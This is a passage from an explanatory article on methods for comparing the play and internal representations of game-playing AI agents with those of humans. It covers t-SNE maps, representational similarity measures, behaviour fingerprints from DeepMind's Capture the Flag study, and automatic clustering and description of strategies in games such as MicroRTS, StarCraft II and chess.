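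Some of these constructions are adversarial, and ordinary data need not cause the same problems. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, guarantee that t-SNE shows groups that are well separated. Their barely separated datasets also keep every point's neighbours in the original order. Even so, a map can't always show which points are near each other. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) describes a dataset by a graph that links each point to its neighbours. It proves that for the overwhelming majority of such graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three are too few when the dataset is large. The theorem counts all possible graphs, though, and game states that follow one another in time may be far more orderly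 than a typical graph. It also gives no estimate of how much of a particular map is wrong.

A researcher can measure how well a map preserves neighbourhoods by listing each state's 30 nearest neighbours among the activation vectors and counting how many are still among its 30 nearest on the map. The advice is also to start from PCA, draw the map at several perplexities and seeds, and rely only on what all the versions show. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, also found perplexities of about 1% of the sample size useful. For 9,000 game states, that would be 90 instead of the usual 5 to 50. Their data came from cells, so this is only a starting point for games.

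### Networks without common axes

All the dots on the Space Invaders map came from one network. This kind of map does not work for comparing two networks. Suppose we copy DQN and exchange units 17 and 203 of the last hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. The copy plays exactly as before, but two numbers in its activation vectors have swapped places. A layer of 512 units allows an enormous number of such rearrangements, and nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights end up with the same one. On a shared map, the activations from the two runs could form separate clusters even if the agents played identically.

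Such and colleagues faced this problem when comparing seven training algorithms on 55 Atari games, with several independent runs of each algorithm they trained themselves. They mapped activations for only one network at a time, so their joint maps, such as the one of Seaquest, use the console's 1,024 bits of memory instead. For each game, they reduced the memory states from all runs to 50 dimensions with PCA, then ran t-SNE once on the combined states with a perplexity of 30. They call this an initial approach. It lets readers compare the game states that agents reach, but it leaves out the networks, so it cannot show whether two agents that reach the same states also represent them alike.

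### Measuring the overlap without a map

One way to test whether two sets of states differ is to train a classifier on the original vectors to guess who produced each state. Such and colleagues trained a small image classifier to name the algorithm that had been playing from a single grey-scale frame. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of frames attributed to an algorithm that really came from it with the share of its frames that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1, and the average was between 0.73 and 0.96, depending on the game. In Seaquest it was 0.88, and the classifier had most trouble telling apart A2C and the two evolutionary methods, which played alike.

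With one person and one agent, the classifier chooses between two answers. If four fifths of the states come from the agent, a classifier that always answers "agent" is right 80% of the time. Averaging its accuracy on human states and its accuracy on agent states corrects for this imbalance. This balanced accuracy, a, is 50% for guessing. It also limits the overlap between the two players, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of their two visit frequencies. The overlap is at most 2(1 − a), so apart from sampling error, a balanced accuracy of 75% means an overlap of at most 50%, and 90% means at most 20%.

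The classifier must be tested on runs it has not seen in training. Successive frames are almost identical, so if frames from one run are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can succeed by recognising the run. Such and colleagues describe their test set only as 20% of the frames, so it is unclear whether they kept each run entirely in one set.

A classifier can tell human play from agent play for trivial reasons. The score on the screen may reveal which player is better, or the paddle may shake slightly when a human controls it. Covering the score and repeating the test with coarser features will show how much of the accuracy remains. If the classifier fails, that is also only weak evidence that the two are alike, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

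The other test looks at neighbours. Take 30 minutes of human play and 120 minutes of agent play, and sample both at one state per second. That gives 1,800 human and 7,200 agent states, so 20% of the total are human. Now find the 50 nearest neighbours of each human state among the activation vectors. If the two players' states are perfectly mixed, about 10 of the 50 will be human, or 20%. If they are completely separate, all 50 will be. With h for the average human share, the index

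M = (h − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2)

runs from 0 for perfect mixing to 1 for separation. A human share of 60% gives 0.5. The Space Invaders map used the same amounts of play. If its developers sampled both players at the same rate, each orange dot would have had about four blue neighbours for every orange one under perfect mixing, and few readers could judge by eye whether the real ratio was four or two.

The average human share can mislead because different patterns can produce the same value. An average of 60% arises if every human state has 30 human neighbours out of 50, but also if half of the human states are perfectly mixed and the other half have only human neighbours. In the second case, the person plays like the agent half the time and entirely differently the rest of the time, so one should look at the share for each state and then watch the isolated stretches of play.

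Successive frames are a problem here too, because a state's nearest neighbours are usually the moments just before and after it. The remedy is to ignore neighbours from the same game, which changes the expected share slightly. If the human play consists of ten three-minute games, excluding one leaves 27 human minutes out of 147, or 18.4%. To test whether a deviation could be chance, one shuffles the labels "human" and "agent" and repeats the calculation many times. The labels are shuffled among whole games because shuffling them among single states would make almost any difference look significant.

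The useful comparison is between how well the agent's states mix with an expert's and how well another expert's do, which requires recordings of several people. A perfect mixing score is the wrong standard because the states of two experts will not mix perfectly, and neither will those from two training runs of the same algorithm.

Both tests work on any encoding, including the console's memory. Both can also take order into account if the analyst joins each state's vector to the next state's vector and runs the test on the pairs. In the A-B-C example, one player produces the pairs AB, BC and CA, and the other produces AC, CB and BA, so their pairs don't mix at all even though their single states mixed perfectly.

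### Comparing two networks on the same states

Representational similarity measures get round the lack of common axes by comparing relations between states. A researcher feeds the same n states to two networks and asks whether states that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The most widely used measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let X and Y be the tables of activations, with one row for each state and one column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. In its linear form,

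CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rearranging the units of either network does not change it.

CKA allows a comparison that a shared map cannot provide. One could train a second network to predict human experts' moves, then use CKA to compare it with the agent's network on the same positions. The second network only models the experts' moves, however, and may represent the game quite differently from the experts themselves. And because CKA requires both networks to be given the same states, it cannot show whether the agent and the experts tend to reach the same states.

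High scores can also arise by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected CKA between unrelated networks rises with the number of units relative to the number of states. For two tables of random noise, each with n rows (states) and d columns (units), it is roughly d/(n + d). With 512 units, as in DQN's last hidden layer, this is 0.34 for 1,000 states and 0.01 for 50,000. A high score by chance is also more likely if a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reports the highest score, especially for deeper networks, which have more pairs of layers to compare.

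To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the rows of Y, so that the states no longer correspond, and recompute the score each time. They count a score only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores, and they rescale it so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the maximum must also be taken over layers for each shuffle. The method assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but successive frames of a game are not, so it would be better to sample game states that are far apart in time.

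Their correction changed a prominent earlier finding that image and text networks become more alike as they grow. The trend largely disappeared in CKA and similar overall measures, but a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours still found significant agreement. That measure is also less prone to chance, because the expected share for unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of states, however many units the networks have. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 states, that is 1%. These results may not hold for game-playing networks, but anyone who compares them would do well to report both kinds of measure.

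Even a CKA of 1 does not imply similar play. Reversing the sign of every weight and bias in a trained DQN's output layer leaves its hidden layers unchanged, so CKA between the original and modified networks is 1 at each hidden layer. But the modified network always picks the action that the original rates worst.

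## Behaviour frequencies of humans and agents in Capture the Flag

Two networks can represent a game identically and still play it differently, so a comparison of playing styles has to include behaviour. One method is to cut each player's games into short segments, sort the segments into types of behaviour and count how often each player shows each type. Jaderberg and colleagues did this for Capture the Flag in 2018. They also examined their agent's network with probes and a t-SNE map, but they included humans only in the behaviour counts.

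### Thirty agents and forty people

The team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player makes a capture by carrying the flag from the opponents' base to their own and touching their own flag with it. This only works while their own flag is at home, so a team that neglects defence may be unable to score. A flag carrier who gets tagged drops the flag. Its owners can then touch it to send it home, or their opponents can pick it up again. The game generates new maps, so players need strategies that do not depend on knowing the layout.

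The agent, FTW ("For The Win"), receives the first-person view at 84 × 84 pixels, 15 times a second, and chooses 4,500 actions per game. Its network has a memory and two recurrent parts, which carry information from one moment to the next. One updates at every step and the other only every few steps. Jaderberg and colleagues call this a temporal hierarchy.

Thirty of these agents trained together in two-against-two games, usually with partners and opponents of similar skill. A single win or loss after thousands of actions gives an agent little guidance, so each agent also had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. From time to time, the training program compared two agents, and if one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, rewards and settings. The program occasionally changed the copied rewards and settings by 20%. In this way,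 the population evolved rewards that helped agents win, while each agent learned to earn its own rewards.

The 40 human participants played in five tournaments of eight people. Each participant played two games against scripted bots of medium skill (Bot 3), then seven in random teams of people and agents. They did not know which players were agents and could not talk to each other. Jaderberg and colleagues labelled the best 20% "strong" and the other 80% "average".

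They measured skill with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, and

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400))

According to Wan (2019), the FTW agents reached a rating of 1600, while strong humans reached 1300 and average humans 1050. Two agents would then have a combined advantage of 600 points over two strong humans, which would give the agents a 97% chance of winning. In the tournament, pairs of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than the pairs of agents they faced.

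### What the agent's network represents

To find out what the agent knew about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames ahead. This gave 200 binary features, with the correct answers taken from the game engine. For each feature they trained a probe on the agent's recurrent state **h**, the activation vector that combines both recurrent parts. The probe was a logistic regression,

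P(yes | **h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**h** + b)))

where training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant b. The data came from 4.5 million game situations. The researchers tested each probe on games that it had not seen in training.

The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the answer is yes than to a random moment when it is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached 91% on the FTW agent, compared with 70% on an agent trained by self-play. They also probed an untrained network to measure how much a probe can read from the activations before any learning.

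Some features could eventually be read from a single unit. After 45,000 training games, information about whether a teammate was holding the flag was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games one unit carried it. The researchers called a unit selective if a single threshold on its activation classified more than 97% of steps correctly. This criterion is weak for rare situations, because if something happens in only 2% of steps, always answering "no" is right 98% of the time. Their plots of the units' activations in different situations are better evidence of selectivity.

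The t-SNE map shows the recurrent states of one agent, coloured by flag status, room type and whether the agent was waiting to return to play after being tagged. States of the same colour clustered together. Unlike the Space Invaders map, it has no points from human play. Adding them would have been harder than for DQN, because FTW's network also receives the agent's previous action and reward, and a person's movements do not correspond exactly to the agent's 540 possible actions.

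The probes and the map describe only the agent, because the 40 human participants supplied no activations. To compare the agent with people, Jaderberg and colleagues instead described play using features of the game, which they could compute for both.

### From two-second segments to fingerprints

They divided each game into two-second segments of 30 agent steps and described every step by 56 binary features. These include which type of room the player is in, which players and bases are visible, where the flags are, whether the other players are near, and who has just tagged someone or captured a flag. Each segment is a table of 30 × 56 = 1,680 yes-or-no values.

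Counting identical tables would be useless, since two segments in which a player does much the same thing will rarely agree in every value. The researchers therefore compressed the tables with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder reads a segment x and returns a bell-shaped probability distribution over vectors z of 128 numbers. The decoder receives a z drawn from that distribution and tries to reconstruct the segment. In its standard form, training minimises

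L = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution, and E is the average over vectors drawn from it. The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the segment badly. The second term keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed bell curve p(z), which discourages the encoder from placing similar segments far apart. The training data were 1,000 games for each kind of agent, with the agents playing in pairs against pairs of Bot 3.

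The researchers then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to the vectors of 400,000 segments. It describes the whole collection as a sum of 32 bell-shaped clouds:

p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), for k from 1 to 32

Each cloud k has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ of the data. A segment most probably belongs to the cloud with the largest πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ). If this product is 0.006 for one cloud, 0.002 for another and practically zero for the rest, the segment has a 75% probability of belonging to the first. Each cloud is a behaviour cluster, and the researchers recognised many of them, including waiting in the opponents' base, defending the home base, following a teammate and crossing an empty room. The researchers chose to use 32 clusters, and other clustering methods might divide the same play differently.

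A five-minute game becomes a sequence of 150 cluster numbers. Counting how often each number occurs over many games gives the player's *behaviour fingerprint*, a list of 32 frequencies.

The frequency of the agent's behaviours changed considerably during training. It started waiting in the opponents' base early on. Around the middle of training it followed teammates very often, then mostly stopped. It defended its home base more again towards the end, when the agents' internal penalty for an opponent capturing the flag had about doubled. Agents without the temporal hierarchy never waited in the opponents' base.

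### The distance between two fingerprints

Jaderberg and colleagues compared fingerprints by the Hellinger distance. For two lists of frequencies p and q that each add up to 1, it is

H(p, q) = √(½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for players who have no behaviour in common. Suppose the only behaviours are attacking, defending and roaming. One player shows them with frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The squared differences between the square roots of these frequencies are 0.0254, 0 and 0.0343. Half their sum is 0.0299, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.17.

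Taking square roots gives rare behaviours more weight. If one player spends 50% of the time attacking and the other 52%, the difference adds about 0.0002 to the sum. If one player never camps and the other camps 2% of the time, it adds 0.02, a hundred times as much. This helps identify distinctive tactics, but a few misclassified segments can also noticeably affect the sum.

Cosine similarity, another common measure, is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. A value of 1 means identical proportions, and the three-behaviour example gives 0.89. The result depends mostly on the frequent behaviours. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) uses cosine similarity to compare the fingerprints of four people and five skill settings of an AI player in a fighting game.

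Neither measure takes account of how alike two behaviours are. Replacing one kind of defence with a slightly different kind changes either measure as much as replacing it with attack. The earth mover's distance does account for similarity, because it measures how far one would have to shift the frequencies to turn one distribution into the other. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) applies it to positions on a map, divided into a 60 × 60 grid. The paper's agent, which learned by imitating human games, followed human routes more closely than the game's built-in bot did. For FTW's clusters, one could use the distances between their centres.

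### Closest to people after 200,000 games

By this distance, human play was closest to the agent after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games. The remaining 250,000 games made the agent stronger but did not bring its mix of behaviours closer to that of humans.

The agent's skill may explain the timing. On the training curve that Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues published in *Capture the Flag* (2019) with the *Science* version of the study, the agent passed the average human at around 100,000 games and the strong human at around 180,000. Its behaviour was therefore most like people's when it was roughly as good as the best of them. Players of equal skill may spend their time in similar ways simply because they get tagged, lose their flag and reach the opponents' base about equally often.

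The result does not establish that the agent played like a human at 200,000 games, because the closest of the versions compared may still be far from human play. As with the states on a map, that distance should be compared with the distance between two groups of people, or between the same people on two different days. Chance alone also produces some distance between two samples of play. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) accounts for this with a two-sample hypothesis test of whether a person's and an agent's movements could plausibly come from the same distribution. A failure to find a difference could still mean that there was too little data.

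The opponents can change a fingerprint too. The agents were recorded in games against Bot 3, whereas people played most of their tournament games in mixed teams that could include FTW agents on either side. If the human fingerprint includes those games, part of the distance between the human and agent fingerprints reflects stronger opposition. Players in the fighting-game study met several opponents, so one can check for this effect there by comparing the same player's fingerprints against different opponents.

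The human fingerprint is also an average over the participants, not just the eight strong ones, so it may not match any individual player. If half the participants always attacked and the other half always defended, their average fingerprint would look like that of a player who does both equally.

A perfect match would show only that humans and agents do the things recorded by the 56 features equally often. They could still differ in how they aim, which the features don't record, or in which behaviours follow which. Two seconds is also a short time in which to recognise a strategy. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate base camping on their map as a sequence of four situations, and a player who waits in the opponents' base for two seconds might be camping or might just be lost. Researchers could also compare transitions between behaviours, since the sequences of cluster numbers preserve their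 order.

More recent fingerprints include some of this information. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (2026) tries to determine whether two Counter-Strike 2 recordings come from the same person. Its 245 features per player and match cover time intervals and conditional relations as well as frequencies. One group of features describes how a player moves just before firing, since some people stop completely and others fire while still moving. Such habits identify a person but may have little to do with strategy, so a fingerprint designed to tell people apart isn't necessarily better for comparing their strategies.

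Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) conclude from the clusters that the agents learn "human-like behaviours, such as following teammates and camping in the opponent's base." The clusters support the claim that both behaviours occurred in agents and people. But the trained agents had largely stopped following teammates, which they attribute to the agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Showing a behaviour at some point in training is much weaker evidence that agents behave like people than using it as often, and in the same circumstances, as people do.

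### Reaction time and aim

Some of the differences in behaviour may come from the agents' faster and more accurate tagging. When an opponent was within a 10-degree cone at the centre of the player's vision, agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, while humans took 559. The gap was wider for successful tags, at 233 milliseconds for agents and 627 for humans. Strong human players were not significantly faster than average ones, so tagging speed does not explain their advantage over other people.

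These differences can alter a fingerprint even when two players follow the same plan. Suppose both spend 60% of their active time attacking and 40% defending, but one spends 5% of the game waiting to return after being tagged and the other spends 20%. Their frequencies for attacking, defending and waiting are then (0.57, 0.38, 0.05) and (0.48, 0.32, 0.20). The Hellinger distance is about 0.17, the same as in the earlier example, where the two players chose to divide their time differently. Leaving out the waiting time and rescaling the rest would reduce the distance to zero.

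To test how much the agents' success depended on their aim, the researchers discarded some of the agents' tags in games against Bot 3, without retraining them. When accuracy fell from the usual 80% to 40%, a little below the human 48%, the agents' chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At about the human level of accuracy, they still won more often than people did, but their average flag margin was similar to people's, so their remaining advantage seems smaller than the win rate suggests.

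The same method was less successful at slowing the agents to human speed. Discarding tags at random delays the next successful one. An average delay of up to 375 milliseconds did not affect the agents' results, but at 448 milliseconds their win rate dropped to 85%. The 448-millisecond delay is still well below the human average of 627 milliseconds, and discarding more tags did not slow the agents further.

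The 2019 version added a better test, using agents that trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds and could adapt their play to it. Strong humans won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This is good evidence that faster tagging did not fully explain the agents' advantage. It does not show which strategy was responsible, and a fingerprint of the delayed agents would be the natural next comparison.

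Human teamwork was also restricted. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports an objection by Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, that the agents do not really collaborate like humans, because each responds separately to what it observes, while people can talk to one another. The people in the tournament could not talk either, so their fingerprint describes silent play with random partners, which may be quite different from how a practised human team plays.

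### Two testers learn the agents' routes

Jaderberg and colleagues also let two professional games testers play as a team, with full communication, against a fixed pair of FTW agents. The first matches all took place on one complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers played exploratory games, studied the agents' preferred routes and drew maps of them. They then coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes. After six hours of practice, they won consistently.

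In a second test, the map changed with every game, as it had during the agents' training, and the testers found no reliable winning strategy. After twelve hours of practice in total, they won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. They won 30% against the agents with the built-in delay. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum noted that the *Science* article left out the testers' success on the fixed map, which appeared only in a supplementary document.

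The testers relied on learning about particular opponents over many games. The agents had a memory during play, but their networks no longer changed, so they could not learn from a series of defeats as the testers had. When the maps changed, the testers no longer knew the layout or the agents' routes, so the two results do not show which kind of knowledge mattered more.

The behaviour fingerprint could easily have missed the weakness that the testers exploited. Its features distinguish a base, a corridor and an empty room, but not one corridor from another. An agent that always takes the left-hand corridor and a person who varies the route could have the same 32 frequencies, even though a human opponent would find the agent much easier to predict.

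## Finding and naming strategies automatically

Every algorithm that sorts play into groups can find only differences that are present in its input, as with the behaviour fingerprint in Capture the Flag. The groups also depend on the researcher's other settings.

### From recordings to a list of strategies

Most algorithms for finding strategies in recorded games need vectors, so a researcher first has to decide what to embed. Activation vectors contain the distinctions that an agent's network makes, but human players have none of their own. Actions are available for both people and agents, but the same action can belong to different plans. For example, a chess player may move a knight to attack or to make room for a bishop. Game features such as "near the opponents' base" are easy to read, but somebody has to think of them in advance.

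Segment length matters too, because short segments may split a plan and a whole game may contain several plans. Counting how often one cluster follows another, as in Zahavy and colleagues' semi-aggregated model, can rejoin short segments.

Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the user requests, and Jaderberg and colleagues requested 32. A researcher can instead try several numbers and keep the one with the highest Caliński-Harabasz score,

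CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

where n is the number of vectors and k the number of clusters. B measures how far the cluster centres lie from the overall average, and W how far the vectors lie from their own centres. A peak at k = 4 means that the vectors form four fairly compact groups. The player may still have seven plans, some of which look alike in the chosen features.

Someone then watches examples from each cluster and names the cluster. The name often includes a purpose, as in "waiting for the flag", although the algorithm had no information about purposes. The segments in a cluster might be similar because they share a strategy, but they might also be similar because they share a map, an opponent or a software fault.

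### Clusters of activations

The module that Zhang and colleagues train along with the agent places each state in the plane and assigns it to the nearest of eight reference points. The whole system trains on the loss

L = L_RL + c (500 L_map + L_cluster)

L_RL is the usual loss of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. L_map is large when the plane does not preserve which activation vectors are close together, and L_cluster is the squared distance between a state's point and its reference point. Because a poorly trained agent's activations have no clear groups, the factor c grows with the agent's average score, reaching 1 when that average is 80% of the game's highest score.

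In the game Ninja, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge to reach a mushroom at the far right. One cluster contained high jumps from the first platform, another contained walks along a ledge before a jump to the same level or lower, and a third contained the final approach to the mushroom. The researchers cut each game wherever the cluster changed, so they did not have to set a fixed segment length.

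Zhang and colleagues conclude that such grouping arises in the network by itself. Their evidence is mixed, because training with the module also makes the clusters denser. On CoinRun, a t-SNE map of an ordinary PPO agent showed no clear clusters, while a map of the agent with the module showed many small ones, so the module may have created some of them. Both agents scored about equally well, so the clusters do not seem necessary for good play.

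Fifteen people each rated the clusters for two of three games. They watched clips sorted by cluster and rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for "consistently display the same skill" was 4.24 in Jumper, 4.10 in FruitBot and 4.30 in Ninja, and the averages for the other two statements were between 4.10 and 4.50. However, the raters could see the researchers' descriptions, such as "makes small jumps", which probably made them more likely to notice the behavior described. The ratings therefore show that people accept the names, but not that they would have come up with them. It is also hard to know how high 4.2 is without ratings for randomly grouped clips.

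A plausible cluster name can mislead. Zhang and colleagues described one Ninja cluster as moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. When they looked at individual states, they found that the agent's approach depended on the wall at the right edge, not the mushroom. In one game where the wall was visible but the mushroom was not, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time, always in the same cluster. A human player would have been looking for the mushroom. The agent and the human would look alike in most games, so a rater who saw only successful clips would have no reason to object to the name.

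Most of these clusters describe single manoeuvres. Clustering activation patterns over a whole game can come closer to identifying a strategy. In a two-dimensional pursuit game, researchers recognised the resulting groups as "head-on" and "L-shaped" manoeuvres. Games with these manoeuvres tended to end in success but also to begin from favourable positions, so the manoeuvres may not have caused the success. The researchers also measured how firmly the network kept to one activation pattern during a game, and this "commitment" correlated with performance.

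### Clusters of play traces

Researchers can cluster human and agent games together by using play traces, which are recordings of play, because these require no access to a network. In *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS*, Yu Xia, Gow and Lucas (2025) tried a method of this kind on 13 programs, but no human players, in MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and attack.

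The researchers recorded a frame whenever the player issued an order and cut the recordings into segments of 32 frames. An autoencoder compressed each segment into a vector of 1,024 numbers, PCA reduced the vectors to 64 dimensions, and k-means sorted them into 10, 13 or 16 clusters. For comparison, they also clustered 18 handcrafted features, mostly the frequencies of different kinds of action. They compared only segments from the same stage of the game, the same map and the same starting side, which keeps the map from determining the clusters. They report results for the openings, so a strategy that begins later in the game cannot appear in those results.

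To score the clusters, Yu Xia and colleagues checked how well they matched the identity of the program that had played. Two of their measures are

homogeneity = 1 − H(A|K) / H(A)

completeness = 1 − H(K|A) / H(K)

where A is the program, K the cluster and H the entropy. Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one program, and completeness is 1 if every program stays in one cluster. They also report adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random clusters. With 16 clusters, the AMI on the maps used for training was 0.677 for the autoencoder that read only actions and 0.622 for the handcrafted features. On a map kept out of training, the values were 0.698 and 0.675. The autoencoder saved the researchers from having to design features, but its clusters were only slightly better.

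The program's name is also a poor substitute for its strategy, as Yu Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two programs each rush in half of their games and defend in the other half. A clustering that perfectly separates rushing from defending would score 0 on homogeneity and completeness, because knowing the cluster would not help to guess the program.

Similarly, in MicroRTS, the algorithm merged the programs MixedBot and Tiamat, which lowers the score, but MixedBot contains Tiamat as a component. The algorithm also split Droplet's games between a cluster of early worker attacks and a cluster of play based on tree search, and Droplet combines the two.

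Other clusters had little to do with strategy. Programs that had crashed ended up with PassiveAI, which does nothing. Another group contained programs that an early attack had overwhelmed before they could show any style. Some games by mayari, one of the strongest programs, landed among the random players because one worker had blocked another's path and made it move back and forth. The program corrected this only after the 32 frames. Human recordings would contain similar accidents, such as a lost connection that makes a player look like a patient defender.

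### Descriptions in temporal logic

A name such as "cautious play" is hard to test because people may understand it differently. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) described clusters with formulas in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences. This language adds operators such as F ("at some point"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. A computer can check whether each recorded game satisfies a formula.

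Sequeira and colleagues used combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player has to destroy an enemy command centre and can first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. One of these buildings, the Starport, provides aircraft that no enemy unit in the scenario can hit. The researchers recorded 1,000 games each by a reinforcement learning agent, a program that acted at random, and an "expert" program that followed six handwritten rules in order of priority. The results therefore do not compare an agent with a human expert. The expert program destroyed the command centre in 52% of its games, the learning agent in 13% and the random program in 4%.

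A feature extractor turned the recordings into 51 features, such as whether the centre had defenders or the player's units were advancing. To cluster whole games, the researchers described the conditions by discounted counts and the actions by their order. For two action features u and v, they averaged

e^(−gap)

over all pairs of moments at which u came before v, where the gap is the number of steps between them. A pair one step apart counts 0.37 and a pair three steps apart counts 0.05, so the result is high when v usually follows soon after u. They clustered the expert's games and the agent's games separately, and the Caliński-Harabasz score peaked at four clusters for both. One of the agent's clusters contained only two games, too few to describe a strategy.

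The researchers then filled in two templates with features:

F(C AND X(G[0, d; r](A)))

F(U[1, 1000; r](A AND NOT(G), G))

The first template means that condition C holds at some point, and the player then performs action A for at least a share r of the following stretch of length d. In the second template, the G inside the brackets stands for a goal, and the player performs A at least a share r of the time until the goal is met. The share r allows for exceptions. Without it, a player who performed an action 95% of the time would fail a formula that requires the action always.

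Many formulas are true of almost any game, so the researchers compared each cluster with the random program. If a formula holds in a share p of the cluster's games and a share q of the random games, its score is

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

provided that p is at least q. In one of the expert's clusters, the player came close to the command centre in every game, but the random program did so in 50% of its games, which gives a score of 0.70. The player also had aircraft at some point in every game of this cluster, compared with only 5% of the random games, and this scored 3.06.

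The best formulas for that cluster describe a player that attacks the command centre with aircraft while its ground units stay still. This agrees with the handwritten rules, as do most of the expert's other formulas. The learning agent had a cluster of 158 games in which it also captured the Starport and then attacked with aircraft, but it used a general order to advance and attack instead of targeting the centre, and it often pulled its ground units back. The two programs shared a broad strategy but carried it out differently. Clustering both programs' games together would show whether the algorithm groups these games without a researcher pointing out the resemblance.

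The match with the expert's rules is encouraging, but Sequeira and colleagues had chosen the feature extractor's unit groups partly with those rules in mind. With human players, nobody would know which distinctions to include. The method finds short tactics, which the researchers must link into strategies themselves, because searching directly through all combinations was infeasible. The random program is a weak comparison later in a game because it may rarely reach the situations where a skilled player has to choose.

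### Strategies written as rules and programs

A temporal-logic formula describes a game after it has happened, but a rule or program can also choose moves. A researcher can therefore run it and compare its play with that of the original player. Krishnan and Martens wrote chess tactics as logical rules that suggest a move whenever certain conditions hold. For example, their rule for a fork suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the opponent's king and another piece. They took seven patterns from PAL, a pattern-learning system from 1992, and tested them on 325,830 positions from online games.

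*Coverage* is the share of positions in which a tactic applies. The fork rule applied in 32% of positions. Two rules about threats applied in 96%, which is too general to say much about a player, and the rule for discovered check hardly ever applied. The quality of the suggestions is measured by

divergence = average of Σᵢ Error(mᵢ) / log₂(1 + i)

The average covers the positions where the tactic applies, and mᵢ is the tactic's i-th suggestion, up to three. Error is the difference between a chess engine's evaluations of its own best move and the suggested move. With Maia, an engine that imitates human players, set to beginner level, five of the seven tactics scored between 1.19 and 5.41, better than the 8.28 for random moves. With Stockfish, all seven did worse than random moves. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

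However, the formula may be biased against the tactics. Three suggestions with an error of 100 each give a divergence of 213, while a single suggestion with the same error gives 100. If the random player suggests only one move per position, as its description implies, this alone could explain why some tactics did worse than random with Stockfish. The tactics also apply in different positions, and a bad move does far more damage in some positions than in others.

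Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, went on to learn such rules from human moves. The work is probably older than its date, since it cites nothing later than 2023. The researchers used *inductive logic programming*, which searches for rules that cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. The positive examples came from 1,297 positions and the moves beginners played in them. On 100 further positions, the rules' suggested moves were closer to the beginners' moves than random choices were, as measured by Stockfish's evaluations. The same procedure could learn one set of rules from an agent and another from human experts. If the agent's rules predicted the experts' moves nearly as well as the experts' own rules did, that would be good evidence of shared tactics.

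Krishnan and colleagues also generated short programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a figure through a grid. On a harvesting task, their method found a program with an average return of 0.66 after trying 28 programs. An older method, LEAPS, reached 0.61 after trying 11,708. LEAPS did better on another task, with 0.80 against 0.66. The programs are readable, but the search rewarded them for solving the task, not for matching an existing player. Krishnan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people understand the strategies and play better after studying them.

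### Automatic and manual analysis of human planning

Researchers rarely have a list of known strategies to check an automatic method against. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021) had one for *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, because Jain and other colleagues had already analysed the same data by hand. The 180 participants, who were not game experts, chose a path through a network of nodes, each with a hidden reward or penalty. Before setting off, they could click on nodes to reveal their values, losing 1 point per click. The nodes nearest the start were worth at most 4 points and the outermost up to 48, so it made sense to look at the outermost nodes first. Unlike a list of chess moves, the clicks show which information a participant looked up and in what order.

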